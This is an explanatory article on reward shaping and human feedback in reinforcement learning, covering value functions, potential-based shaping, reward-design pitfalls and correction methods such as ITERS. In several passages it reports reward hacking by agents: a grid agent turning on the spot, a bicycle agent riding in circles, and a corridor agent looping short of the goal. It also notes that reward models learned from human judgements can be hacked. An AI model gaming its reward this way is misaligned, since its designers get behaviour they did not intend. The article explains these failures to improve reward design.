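# Reward shaping from human feedback in reinforcement learning

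## Reward, value and what shaping adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward shaping adds extra reward during training to help the agent learn faster. This extra reward can come from a formula or from a person, called the trainer, who watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. These signals are called evaluative feedback because the trainer uses them to judge what the agent did, rather than to demonstrate the task or tell the agent what to do next.

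It is often easier to judge how well a task is done than to do it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, note that a trainer must be able to judge the agent's behaviour accurately but need not be an expert at performing the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the example of flying a simulated helicopter, which someone without a pilot's skill cannot demonstrate but may still be able to judge.

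It is less obvious how the agent should use a press of the approval button. The button produces a number, as a reward function does, but whether the agent should treat that number as reward depends on the difference between reward and value.

### Reward and value

At each step, the agent observes that it is in a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves it to a next state s′ and gives it a reward r. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The task reward, R, is the function that determines the reward at each step. It defines the objective, and the designer uses it to judge the finished agent.

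Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs a way to weigh a reward now against a reward later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step that it lies in the future. The return from a given moment is the sum of all the rewards from then on, each with its discount:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

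A value function gives the expected return. V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in s and follows its policy afterwards. The value of an action therefore depends on the value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might choose. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

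The designer writes the reward function, which assigns a reward to each individual step. The value function follows from the reward, the environment's response to each action and the policy, so a change in any of the three changes it. The agent has to estimate the value function from experience.

In a simple example, an agent moves left or right along a corridor of five cells: A, B, C, D and the goal G. A move left from A leaves it in A. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to move right from every cell. Under this policy, D has a value of 1 because the next move reaches G. C is one step further away, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. By the same rule, B has a value of 0.81 and A has a value of 0.729. G has a value of 0 because no reward follows it.

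| Cell | Best value V | Q for moving right | Q for moving left | V for an agent that moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.336 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.472 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.712 |

At C both moves give zero reward, so the agent can't choose between them by immediate reward, but their values differ. Moving right leads to D and has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while moving left leads to B and has a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Under the best policy, the advantage of moving left is therefore 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171, and the advantage of moving right is 0.

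The last column shows how much value depends on the policy. An agent that flips a coin at every step can expect only 0.275 from A, though the corridor and the rewards are the same. Value also depends on the environment. If the door between D and G stuck half the time, so that the agent had to try again, the best value of D would drop to 0.909 and that of A to 0.663. Delay lowers value here because of discounting. With γ = 1, all four cells would be worth 1 under the best policy, and a detour would not reduce the agent's return.

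### Learning values from experience

An agent that does not know how its environment works cannot calculate such a table. Temporal-difference learning lets it improve its estimates after every step instead. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, it compares its old estimate for s with the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error, δ:

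δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Two common algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, apply the same idea to Q. Q-learning compares the old estimate with the reward plus γ times the highest Q available in the next state, while SARSA uses the Q of the action the agent actually takes next. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) describes actor-critic designs, in which the agent keeps a policy separate from its values and adjusts both with δ. A positive δ makes the action just taken more likely, and a negative δ makes it less likely.

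Suppose all the estimates in the corridor start at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent walks straight from A to G each time. On the first walk, the first three moves change nothing because the rewards and estimates are all 0. The last move gives δ = 1 and raises V(D) to 0.5. Each of the next three walks spreads the effect of the reward back by one more cell. The second walk raises V(C) to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 and V(D) to 0.75. The third raises V(B) above 0, and the fourth raises V(A) to 0.046, still far below the 0.729 it eventually approaches.

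Once the value estimates are accurate, the TD error δ is negative immediately after a mistake, even when the reward is 0. For example, a step left from C gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, which is exactly the step's advantage. At the start of training, both this step and the correct one give δ = 0.

### Sparse reward and the trainer's judgement

Rewards are sparse when very few steps give one that distinguishes good actions from bad, and delayed when they come long after the actions that led to them. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) illustrates both with chess, where a win gives a reward of 1, a loss gives −1, and every earlier move gives 0, however good or bad it was. The agent has nothing to learn from until it reaches an informative reward, and it then has to work out which of its earlier actions led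 to that reward.

An agent that moves at random in the corridor needs 20 moves on average to get from A to G, although the shortest route takes 4. If the goal were 100 moves away, the average would be 10,100, because it grows roughly with the square of the distance. If every wrong move sent the agent back to the start, it would need about two million moves on average to reach a goal only 20 moves away.

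A trainer who can see the whole corridor does not have to wait for the agent to reach G before judging a move. Knox and Stone argue that a person watching an agent has a model of where its behaviour leads, so their approval of a single move already includes a judgement of its long-term effect. The feedback is delayed only by the time the trainer takes to decide and press the button. Disapproval of a step left from C can therefore give the agent, in its first episode, roughly what the error of −0.171 would give it after many episodes.

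They conclude that task reward is flawless but carries little information, while human feedback carries much more but is flawed because people "make mistakes, often have low standards, get bored". Task reward is flawless by definition, since together with the environment it determines which policies are best, but it may not capture what the designer wanted. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists imperfect stand-ins for the real objective among the common defects of reward functions, along with sparsity and delay.

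Results from Tetris fit the contrast. In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone compared agents that learned only from a trainer's feedback with four other learners that used the task reward. By the third game, the human-trained agents were clearing about 66 lines per game, while one of the others cleared 5 and the remaining three had not begun to learn. Those three eventually did much better, with peaks of 3,183 lines after 1,500 games, 586,103 after 3,000 and 348,895 after 5,000. Knox and Stone mention an improved version of their own agent that by informal estimate played five to ten times better, still well short of all three. Because the agents differed in learning algorithm as well as training signal, the comparison cannot measure how much the feedback itself contributed.

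The same pattern appeared in Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. Agents that people had trained did much better in the early episodes, but many of the agents learning from task reward later overtook them. A designer who has both human feedback and task reward would like agents to learn quickly at first without limiting how well they eventually perform.

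### Two meanings of "shaping"

The term "shaping" comes from the psychology of animal training, where it means "the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response" (*Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*). Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces its first appearance in print to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals". Skinner had first tried the procedure by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball with its beak. The 1951 article explains the method with a dog. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above that line. When the dog raises its head more often, the trainer picks a slightly higher line and rewards only the movements that clear it.

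Some early work with machines kept close to this. Kaplan and colleagues trained a robotic dog, and Blumberg and colleagues a simulated one, the way animal trainers use a clicker, rewarding the right movement with a sound. But most researchers in reinforcement learning use "shaping" more narrowly, for methods that combine a shaping signal and the task reward, R, into one signal (Knox and Stone, 2009). A shaping reward, F, is extra reward that the agent receives only during training. The agent learns from R + F, but the designer judges it by R alone.

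In the corridor, a trainer who followed Skinner would reward the agent for reaching B, then, once it did so easily, only for reaching C, and so on until only reaching G was rewarded. This procedure uses one reward signal and gradually raises the standard for receiving it. A designer who adds a shaping reward F instead keeps the reward of 1 at G throughout and gives, say, a further 0.1 for each step to the right. The agent then receives two signals, and the policy that is best for their sum may not be the best for R alone. Policy invariance is the property that the best policies are the same with and without F. The standard way to ensure it is to derive F from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state.

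Najar and Chetouani use "shaping" more broadly than either tradition does, to mean any method of feeding human advice into a reinforcement learner. So readers have to check which meaning an author intends.

### Three uses of a trainer's feedback

A designer who has both a task reward and a trainer can add the trainer's feedback to the reward, replace the reward with it, or leave the reward unchanged and use the feedback to influence the agent's choice of actions or its policy updates. Bahrpeyma also classifies methods by how they relate to the task reward, but includes a further class for methods that redistribute an existing reward over the steps of an episode or recompute it as if the agent had been pursuing another goal.

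Suppose that the agent in the corridor steps right from A and the trainer presses the approval button.

If the designer adds feedback to the task reward, the agent trains on R′ = R + Rʰ, where Rʰ is the number the button stands for. If Rʰ is 0.2, the step from A now gives a reward of 0.2, and with α = 0.5 the estimate for A rises to 0.1 on the first walk. Without feedback, it stayed at 0 until the fourth. Thomaz and Breazeal built an agent for a virtual kitchen that learned from the sum of human and task reward in this way. The reward of 1 at G is still part of the signal, so the designer can ask whether adding feedback has changed the best policy. However, the values now estimate future approval together with future task reward, and the agent may take detours to collect approval.

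Under reward replacement, the reward of 1 at G plays no part in training. The agent learns from the trainer's feedback, or from a feedback model, Ĥ, that predicts it, and its goal is whatever the trainer approves of. If the trainer approved of the agent stopping at D, the agent would have no reason to go on. TAMER, the method behind the Tetris agents, works this way. So does the usual training of language models on human preferences, in which a learned reward model replaces a task reward that nobody knows how to write. The designer needs no reward function, and a trainer who cannot program can set the goal and later change it. But policy invariance loses its meaning because, as Bahrpeyma points out, one cannot say whether a substitute reward preserves the best policies of the original task unless an explicit construction relates the two.

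The remaining option leaves the reward for the step from A at 0 and makes the agent more likely to step right next time. Suppose feedback raises the chance of moving right from one half to 0.8 in every cell. The average trip from A to G then falls from 20 moves to about 6, so the agent reaches the reward far more often. A Q-learning agent would still settle on best values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, provided it keeps trying both moves in every cell and lowers its learning rate suitably over time. Bad feedback slows such an agent down but does not change the goal, as long as the feedback's influence on the agent's choices fades.

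Some methods write feedback directly into Q, treating it as the action's long-run value. They leave the reward function unchanged, so they belong with the methods that act on the agent's choices. Others use the feedback as an advantage when they update the policy. Zhang and colleagues describe one, COACH, whose designers take approval to mean that an action was better than the agent's current policy would usually manage. COACH is hard to classify because, if the agent receives no task reward as well, the trainer sets its goal as in reward replacement, even though the reward function has not been altered.

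The term "reward shaping" can obscure these differences. Zhang and colleagues use it as a heading both for methods that add feedback to a task reward and for methods in which feedback is the only reward, as do Najar and Chetouani. Bahrpeyma reserves the term for adding feedback to a task reward, because the proofs of policy invariance apply directly only to that case. A designer who trains an agent on approval alone therefore can't rely on the guarantee that reward shaping preserves the best policy.

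## Writing the task reward and checking what it asks for

If the task reward is wrong, the agent will learn the wrong behavior, even if the learning algorithm works well. The designer chooses which outcomes to score and how much each is worth, and sets the discount factor and the conditions that end an episode.

### Choosing and weighing outcomes

The standard textbooks advise designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve and let it work out how. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes how to turn a loose aim into outcomes to reward. The designer lists everything the agent should do and asks why each item matters. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic and avoiding road works both matter because they save time, so the designer replaces them with a single objective, short trips. Avoiding tolls and saving fuel both reduce cost. The designer then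 chooses a measure for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds. Peak acceleration, which Shi and Knox suggest as a measure of collisions, is a poor one because it can stay low when a car scrapes a parked van. They advise using several measures when one is easy to game.

The outcomes also need weights, which Shi and Knox find by asking a person to choose between imaginary trips. Suppose each minute of a trip and each dollar it costs lowers the return by its own fixed amount. Someone who would pay a $4 toll to save ten minutes values a minute at more than 40 cents. If they would not pay $10 to save ten minutes, they value a minute at less than a dollar. Each answer rules out part of the remaining range, and the method picks questions that cut it roughly in half. Shi and Knox give a bound on the number of questions but report no experiment with people. A single careless answer would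 permanently rule out the right weights.

When an agent takes risks, its reward must get the relative sizes of outcomes right as well as their order. Knox's 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a successful drive a reward of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. That order is sensible, but a car that crashes on one drive in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores higher than a parked car. Driving scores higher than staying parked until the chance of a crash reaches one in six. To lower that limit to one crash in a million drives, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 10 million.

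### Step penalties, discounting and the end of the episode

Adding the same number to the reward at every step can change which policy is best if the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts, while multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not. For example, we can add a pit to the left of A in the corridor from the previous section, with no discounting (γ = 1), so that falling in ends the episode with a reward of −1. The table shows the return from A when the designer adds a constant to the reward for every move.

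| Added to every move | Straight to G (4 moves) | To G in 100 moves | Into the pit (1 move) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 1.4 | 11 | −0.9 | Put off reaching G |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Any route to G |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | −9 | −1.1 | Straight to G |
| −1 | −3 | −99 | −2 | Into the pit |

A small step penalty makes the agent head for G quickly. Once the penalty exceeds two-thirds, the agent gets a higher total reward by entering the pit than by walking to G.

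Knox recommends rewards whose sum has a plain meaning. If an agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, the return is the negative of the time taken. If it instead receives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, the undiscounted return is the number of steps towards the goal, and the agent can collect more reward by stepping back and forth than by arriving.

The discount factor, γ, can also change the best policy. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a fork where going left brings an immediate reward of 10, while going right brings 0, then 50, then −50. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 8 at γ = 0.2, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 at γ = 0.9. Going right is therefore better only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range the 50 is heavily discounted, and above it the later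 −50 cancels most of the gain. For this reason, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats the reward function and the discount factor as a pair that together rank the agent's possible trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

Converting γ into time makes its effect easier to see. Knox gives the example of a car that makes a decision every tenth of a second. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses 90% of its weight if it lies 23 seconds ahead and 99% if it lies 46 seconds ahead, so a crash a minute away barely counts. With γ = 0.999, a reward has to lie nearly four minutes ahead to lose 90% of its weight. Knox separates the discount that belongs to the task from the one that a learning algorithm uses to keep training stable, and advises using no discount in the task itself if the task ends, while letting the algorithm use a lower γ if necessary.

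The designer also has to distinguish a real ending from a time limit. Nothing follows G, so its value is 0. But if a time limit stops the agent just as it steps from C to D, D still has a value of 1, so with γ = 0.9 the step is worth 0.9. An agent that treats the time limit as a real ending gives D a value of 0 and learns that this step towards the goal is worth nothing.

### What a reward can express

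So far the designer has only had to find the right numbers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that these numbers always exist, because it holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. The usual kind of reward is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state).

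Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each way allows some tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. A smaller example, with two states and two actions, shows why. The agent should take a different action in each state, and two policies do this. The reward for one step cannot depend on what the agent does elsewhere, so if both policies are best, each action is best in each state. A policy that fails the task by taking the same action in both states then does equally well.

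A designer who wants one particular policy never has this problem. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes, a reward of 1 for that policy's action and −1 for any other is enough, but the designer then has to know the right action in every state. For a small environment whose workings the designer knows, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all, so the designer needs to know where the agent will work.

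Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between uncertain prospects, each of which is a probability distribution over histories. A Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

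- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition is that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. The value u of step t followed by a history h is then u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). This is the ordinary sum of discounted rewards, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

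Some reasonable goals violate these conditions. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while using at most 5 units of energy on average. Plan A makes 4 deliveries with 4 units, and plan B makes 10 with 8 units, so only A is allowed. Now give each plan an even chance of being cancelled. A then averages 2 deliveries with 2 units, and B averages 5 with 4 units, so B is now allowed and preferred. The preference has reversed, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can also violate continuity.

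Risk aversion can violate the fifth condition. In another of their examples, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it cares enough about a predictable total, it should choose the opposite of what it received, but a Markov reward on the current state cannot express this preference. The designer can fix this by including the first reward in the state. Similarly, recording the direction of the last move in the state lets a reward penalise changes of direction. A failure of completeness is harder to fix. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who encodes a goal as reward has already assumed that all its parts are comparable.

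### Flaws in published driving rewards

Most documented mistakes are much simpler than these. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents and examined 10 of them in detail, usually with help from their authors. They developed eight checks for any reward function. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

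| Check | What to look for | Finding in driving research |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 publications used shaping |
| Wrong preferences | A worse drive with a higher return | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Too high an acceptable chance of failure | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
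| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages | A racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters but has no effect on the return | Example: passenger comfort |
| Redundant outcomes | The same harm counted twice | Example: penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the agent does well | All 8 teams that described their process |
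| Incomplete description | No stated discount, time step or ending | 9 of 10 publications |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. If a reward adds 1 for each stretch of progress and subtracts 1 for a crash, a car that crashes after four stretches gets a return of 3, while the parked car gets 0. For the third, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return under each reward. Even under the most cautious reward, driving scores at least as well as staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers do. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where road safety is not a fair standard.

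One defence of these small crash penalties is that a large one might teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or keep the full penalty in the task reward and use temporary shaping to soften it early in training. Of the publications they examined in detail, they found eight that used shaping. None of the eight separated it from the task reward, so nobody could tell which part expressed the goal. Applying the checks takes judgement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and describes searching by hand for every unintended incentive as impractical.

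### Trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found the same habit outside driving research. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To study the effects, they used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gets hungry unless it keeps eating, cannot eat while it is thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true success is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends without hunger. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

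They first trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true measure. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. A reward that a designer has tuned with one set-up may therefore do badly with another.

They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm. All but one added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the true measure alone. In the easy layout, with food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final rewards favoured the right behaviour, but only 47% did in the hardest layout. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did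 much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The study covers one small task and most of the participants were students, but these errors occurred even though the task was simple.

The interviews suggest a cause. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and turned the ranking into rewards, without working out how much reward an agent would collect over time. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent earns 0.3 on most steps there, while going to the food risks many steps at −1.

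This confuses reward with value. The same mistake in the corridor would be to give the agent each cell's best value as a reward for entering it. An agent at D could then enter G for a reward of, say, 1, or step between C and D forever, which returns about 9.5 at γ = 0.9. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a similar result for a three-state example. When a learned reward matches the true values, the agent that maximises it averages −1 per step, though the best policy has a positive average.

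The best reward can still depend on the set-up when the search for it is automated. *RDA* (2026), which presents an AI agent that designs rewards, defines the best reward as the one whose trained policy best fits an instruction under a given learning algorithm. By that definition, the best reward can change with the algorithm.

### Guidance or correction

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when an agent finds a policy that earns a high return but that the designer did not want. DeepMind (2020) attributes it to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and reward models learned from human judgements can also be hacked. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent had to cross a five-by-five grid. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal,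 −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning on the spot. After training, it turned on the spot and never moved forward.

A trainer would disapprove of this agent, just as they would of a beginner wandering in the corridor, but the two agents need different help. Knox and colleagues suggest testing for loopholes by comparing the return of the unwanted behaviour with that of a better alternative. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, walking straight to G has a higher return than wandering, so the reward is right and the agent has yet to learn. The trainer's feedback should guide it to G sooner without changing the goal. On the grid, turning has a return of 0, while a route with eight steps forward has a return of −7, so the reward favours turning and more training would only strengthen the agent's preference for it.

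Policy invariance is useful only when the task reward is right, because it keeps a trainer's mistakes from changing which policy is best. If the task reward is wrong, shaping from a potential function, which the next section explains, would still leave turning on the spot as the best policy. Feedback then has to change the goal and keep its influence, because an agent that returns to the original reward can return to the original behaviour. But this also makes the trainer's errors part of the goal.

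### Correcting a reward with marked behaviour

Gajcin and colleagues designed a method for this second case, called ITERS. It keeps the flawed reward and adds a learned penalty for behaviour that the user rejects. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, and the user sees its ten best episodes according to the current reward.
2. The user marks stretches of bad behaviour and can say what was wrong with them by pointing to a feature of the state, to the actions, or to a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".
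3. The program makes 10,000 variations of each marked stretch. It keeps what the user pointed to and randomises the rest.
4. A neural network learns from these to predict how many times the user has marked a given stretch.
5. The agent resumes training on R′ = R − λM, where M is the network's prediction for the most recent steps and λ sets the strength of the correction.

Gajcin and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign but describe the added term as a penalty that grows with the number of marks. On the grid, with λ = 0.1 and three marks against turning, each further turn would lower the total reward by about 0.3. Without discounting, 24 turns would then lower it more than the eight-step route to the goal would.

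The ITERS experiments used three tasks and no human participants. Simple rules decided which stretches to mark. The table gives the most successful value of λ for each task and the average number of marks over three runs.

| Task | Missing from the reward | What the simulated user marked | λ | Marks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | 0.1 | 3 | Matched an agent trained on the correct reward within 50 rounds |
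| Highway driving | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 2 | 123.33 | Changed lanes as rarely as an agent trained on the correct reward |
| Stock management | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in seven days | 0.5 | 4.34 | Matched an agent trained on the correct reward within 30 rounds |

Three or four marked stretches were enough where the bad behaviour always looked much the same. On the highway, the simulated user had to mark about thirty times as many, because speeds and positions vary continuously and the agent could change lanes too often in many different ways.

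The results depend heavily on λ. On the grid, 0.01 and 0.05 were too weak to correct the agent within 50 rounds, while 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because the penalty also spread to good actions. On the highway, 0.5 and 1 were both too weak. Gajcin and colleagues could compare these settings because they had the correct reward. A designer who needs ITERS lacks that reward and would have to choose λ by watching the agent. The penalty also depends on several past steps, so it is not a Markov reward unless the agent's state includes them. An agent that sees only its present lane and speed cannot tell whether its next lane change will be its first or third in five steps.

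## Adding a shaping reward without changing the best policy

When the task reward is right but the agent rarely reaches it, a designer can add a shaping reward to guide the agent there. However, the agent may pursue the shaping reward instead of the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

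The same fault can appear in the corridor. Suppose the designer keeps the reward of 1 for entering G and adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right, with γ = 0.9. From B, walking to G earns 0.5, 0.5 and then 1.5, for a discounted total of 2.17. Stepping back and forth between B and C forever earns 0.5 on every other move, for a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63. The best policy under this reward is to walk right as far as D and then move back and forth between C and D, never entering G.

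With a bonus below about 0.27, reaching the goal would still be the best choice. But that limit depends on the task, and at γ = 0.99 it falls to about 0.02. In a larger environment with many possible loops, the designer would have to check every loop.

### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that needs no such check. The designer gives each state s a potential, Φ(s), and the agent receives the discounted change in potential when it moves from s to s′:

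F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that R + F has exactly the same best policies as R, whatever numbers the designer chooses for Φ.

To see why, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Shaping adds this to its return:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on entering s₁ and loses γΦ(s₁) on leaving it. The same happens at every later state except the last, so the sum collapses:

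shaped return = return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term for the last state disappears if the designer gives that state a potential of 0. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to nothing as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. For every policy, therefore:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here Q′ is the value with shaping. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the order of the actions does not change. The identity holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper.

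We can test the loop between B and C again, using the best values from the first section as potentials: 0.729 for A, 0.81 for B, 0.9 for C, 1 for D and 0 for G. The step from B to C gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the step back gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The step back comes one move later, so discounting it to the start of the lap means each lap lowers the return by 0.9 × 0.171 = 0.154. Moving back and forth forever has a shaped return of −0.81, while walking to G has a shaped return of 0. The difference is 0.81, the same as without shaping.

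A badly chosen potential also doesn't change the best policy. Suppose the designer gives A a potential of 3 and every other cell 0. Stepping left from B into A then earns 2.7 at once. If the agent stays in A by walking into the wall, it loses 0.3 on every move, and these losses add up to 2.7 after discounting. Going left therefore earns nothing in total, while walking to G from B still earns 0.81. But because the agent receives the 2.7 before the losses build up, an inexperienced agent will waste time in A before it learns that going left earns nothing.

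### What other shaping rewards can do

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If no potential function can produce a given shaping reward, that reward makes the wrong policy best for at least one combination of environment and task reward. The designer's own task may not be one of those combinations.

No potential function produces a bonus of 0.1 for each step right in the corridor, because the moves between B and C would require Φ(C) to be −0.47 and the moves between C and D would require it to be −0.53. The best policy is still to walk to G, since the bonus is below 0.27. If G were worth only 0.3, the same bonus would make the agent move back and forth between C and D. A designer needs to know something about the environment, such as how much G is worth, to be sure that a bonus like this won't change the best policy. A potential-based reward requires no such knowledge.

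*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve the best policies. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues, for tasks that end, that can give the agent any bonus and then subtracts all of it before the end of the episode. To cancel a bonus of 0.5 two steps later at γ = 0.9, the method must subtract 0.5 / 0.81 = 0.617, because later rewards are discounted. The method has to store the bonuses it has given, whereas a potential-based reward depends only on the states before and after the current move.

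### Using the best values as the potential

Ng and colleagues' theorem allows any potential, but some help far more than others. If V* and Q* are the values under the best policy and the designer sets Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for an action is:

R(s, a) + γ × expected V*(s′) − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the action's advantage under the best policy. The expected shaped reward is therefore 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every worse action.

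| Cell | Potential | Shaped reward for moving right | Shaped reward for moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 |
| B | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |

Even the move from D into G gives 0, because the reward of 1 cancels the loss of D's potential. An agent that considers only its next reward will choose correctly in every cell, because the shaped reward already accounts for later rewards.

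These numbers are also the temporal-difference errors from the first section, with Φ in place of V. A shaped agent receives them from the first step, while an unshaped agent must first learn accurate value estimates.

The identity applies to expected rewards, so the shaped reward on a single step can still depend on luck. If the door between D and G sticks half the time, D has a best value of 0.909. The shaped reward for trying the door is then 0.091 when it opens and −0.091 when it sticks, with an average of 0. A negative shaped reward on one attempt therefore doesn't mean that trying the door was a mistake.

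This is one reason a trainer's judgement can be useful. If approval of a single move already accounts for where the move leads, as Knox and Stone argued, it carries the same kind of information as this table. But trainers tend to reward good moves with a positive number, while the table gives them 0. A trainer who gives 0.5 for every step right and no feedback for steps left creates the same problem as the bicycle reward. The designer can avoid this by asking the trainer how promising each state is and using the answers as potentials. Later sections cover two alternatives, turning arbitrary advice into a potential and reading feedback directly as an advantage.

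### Shaping and initial values

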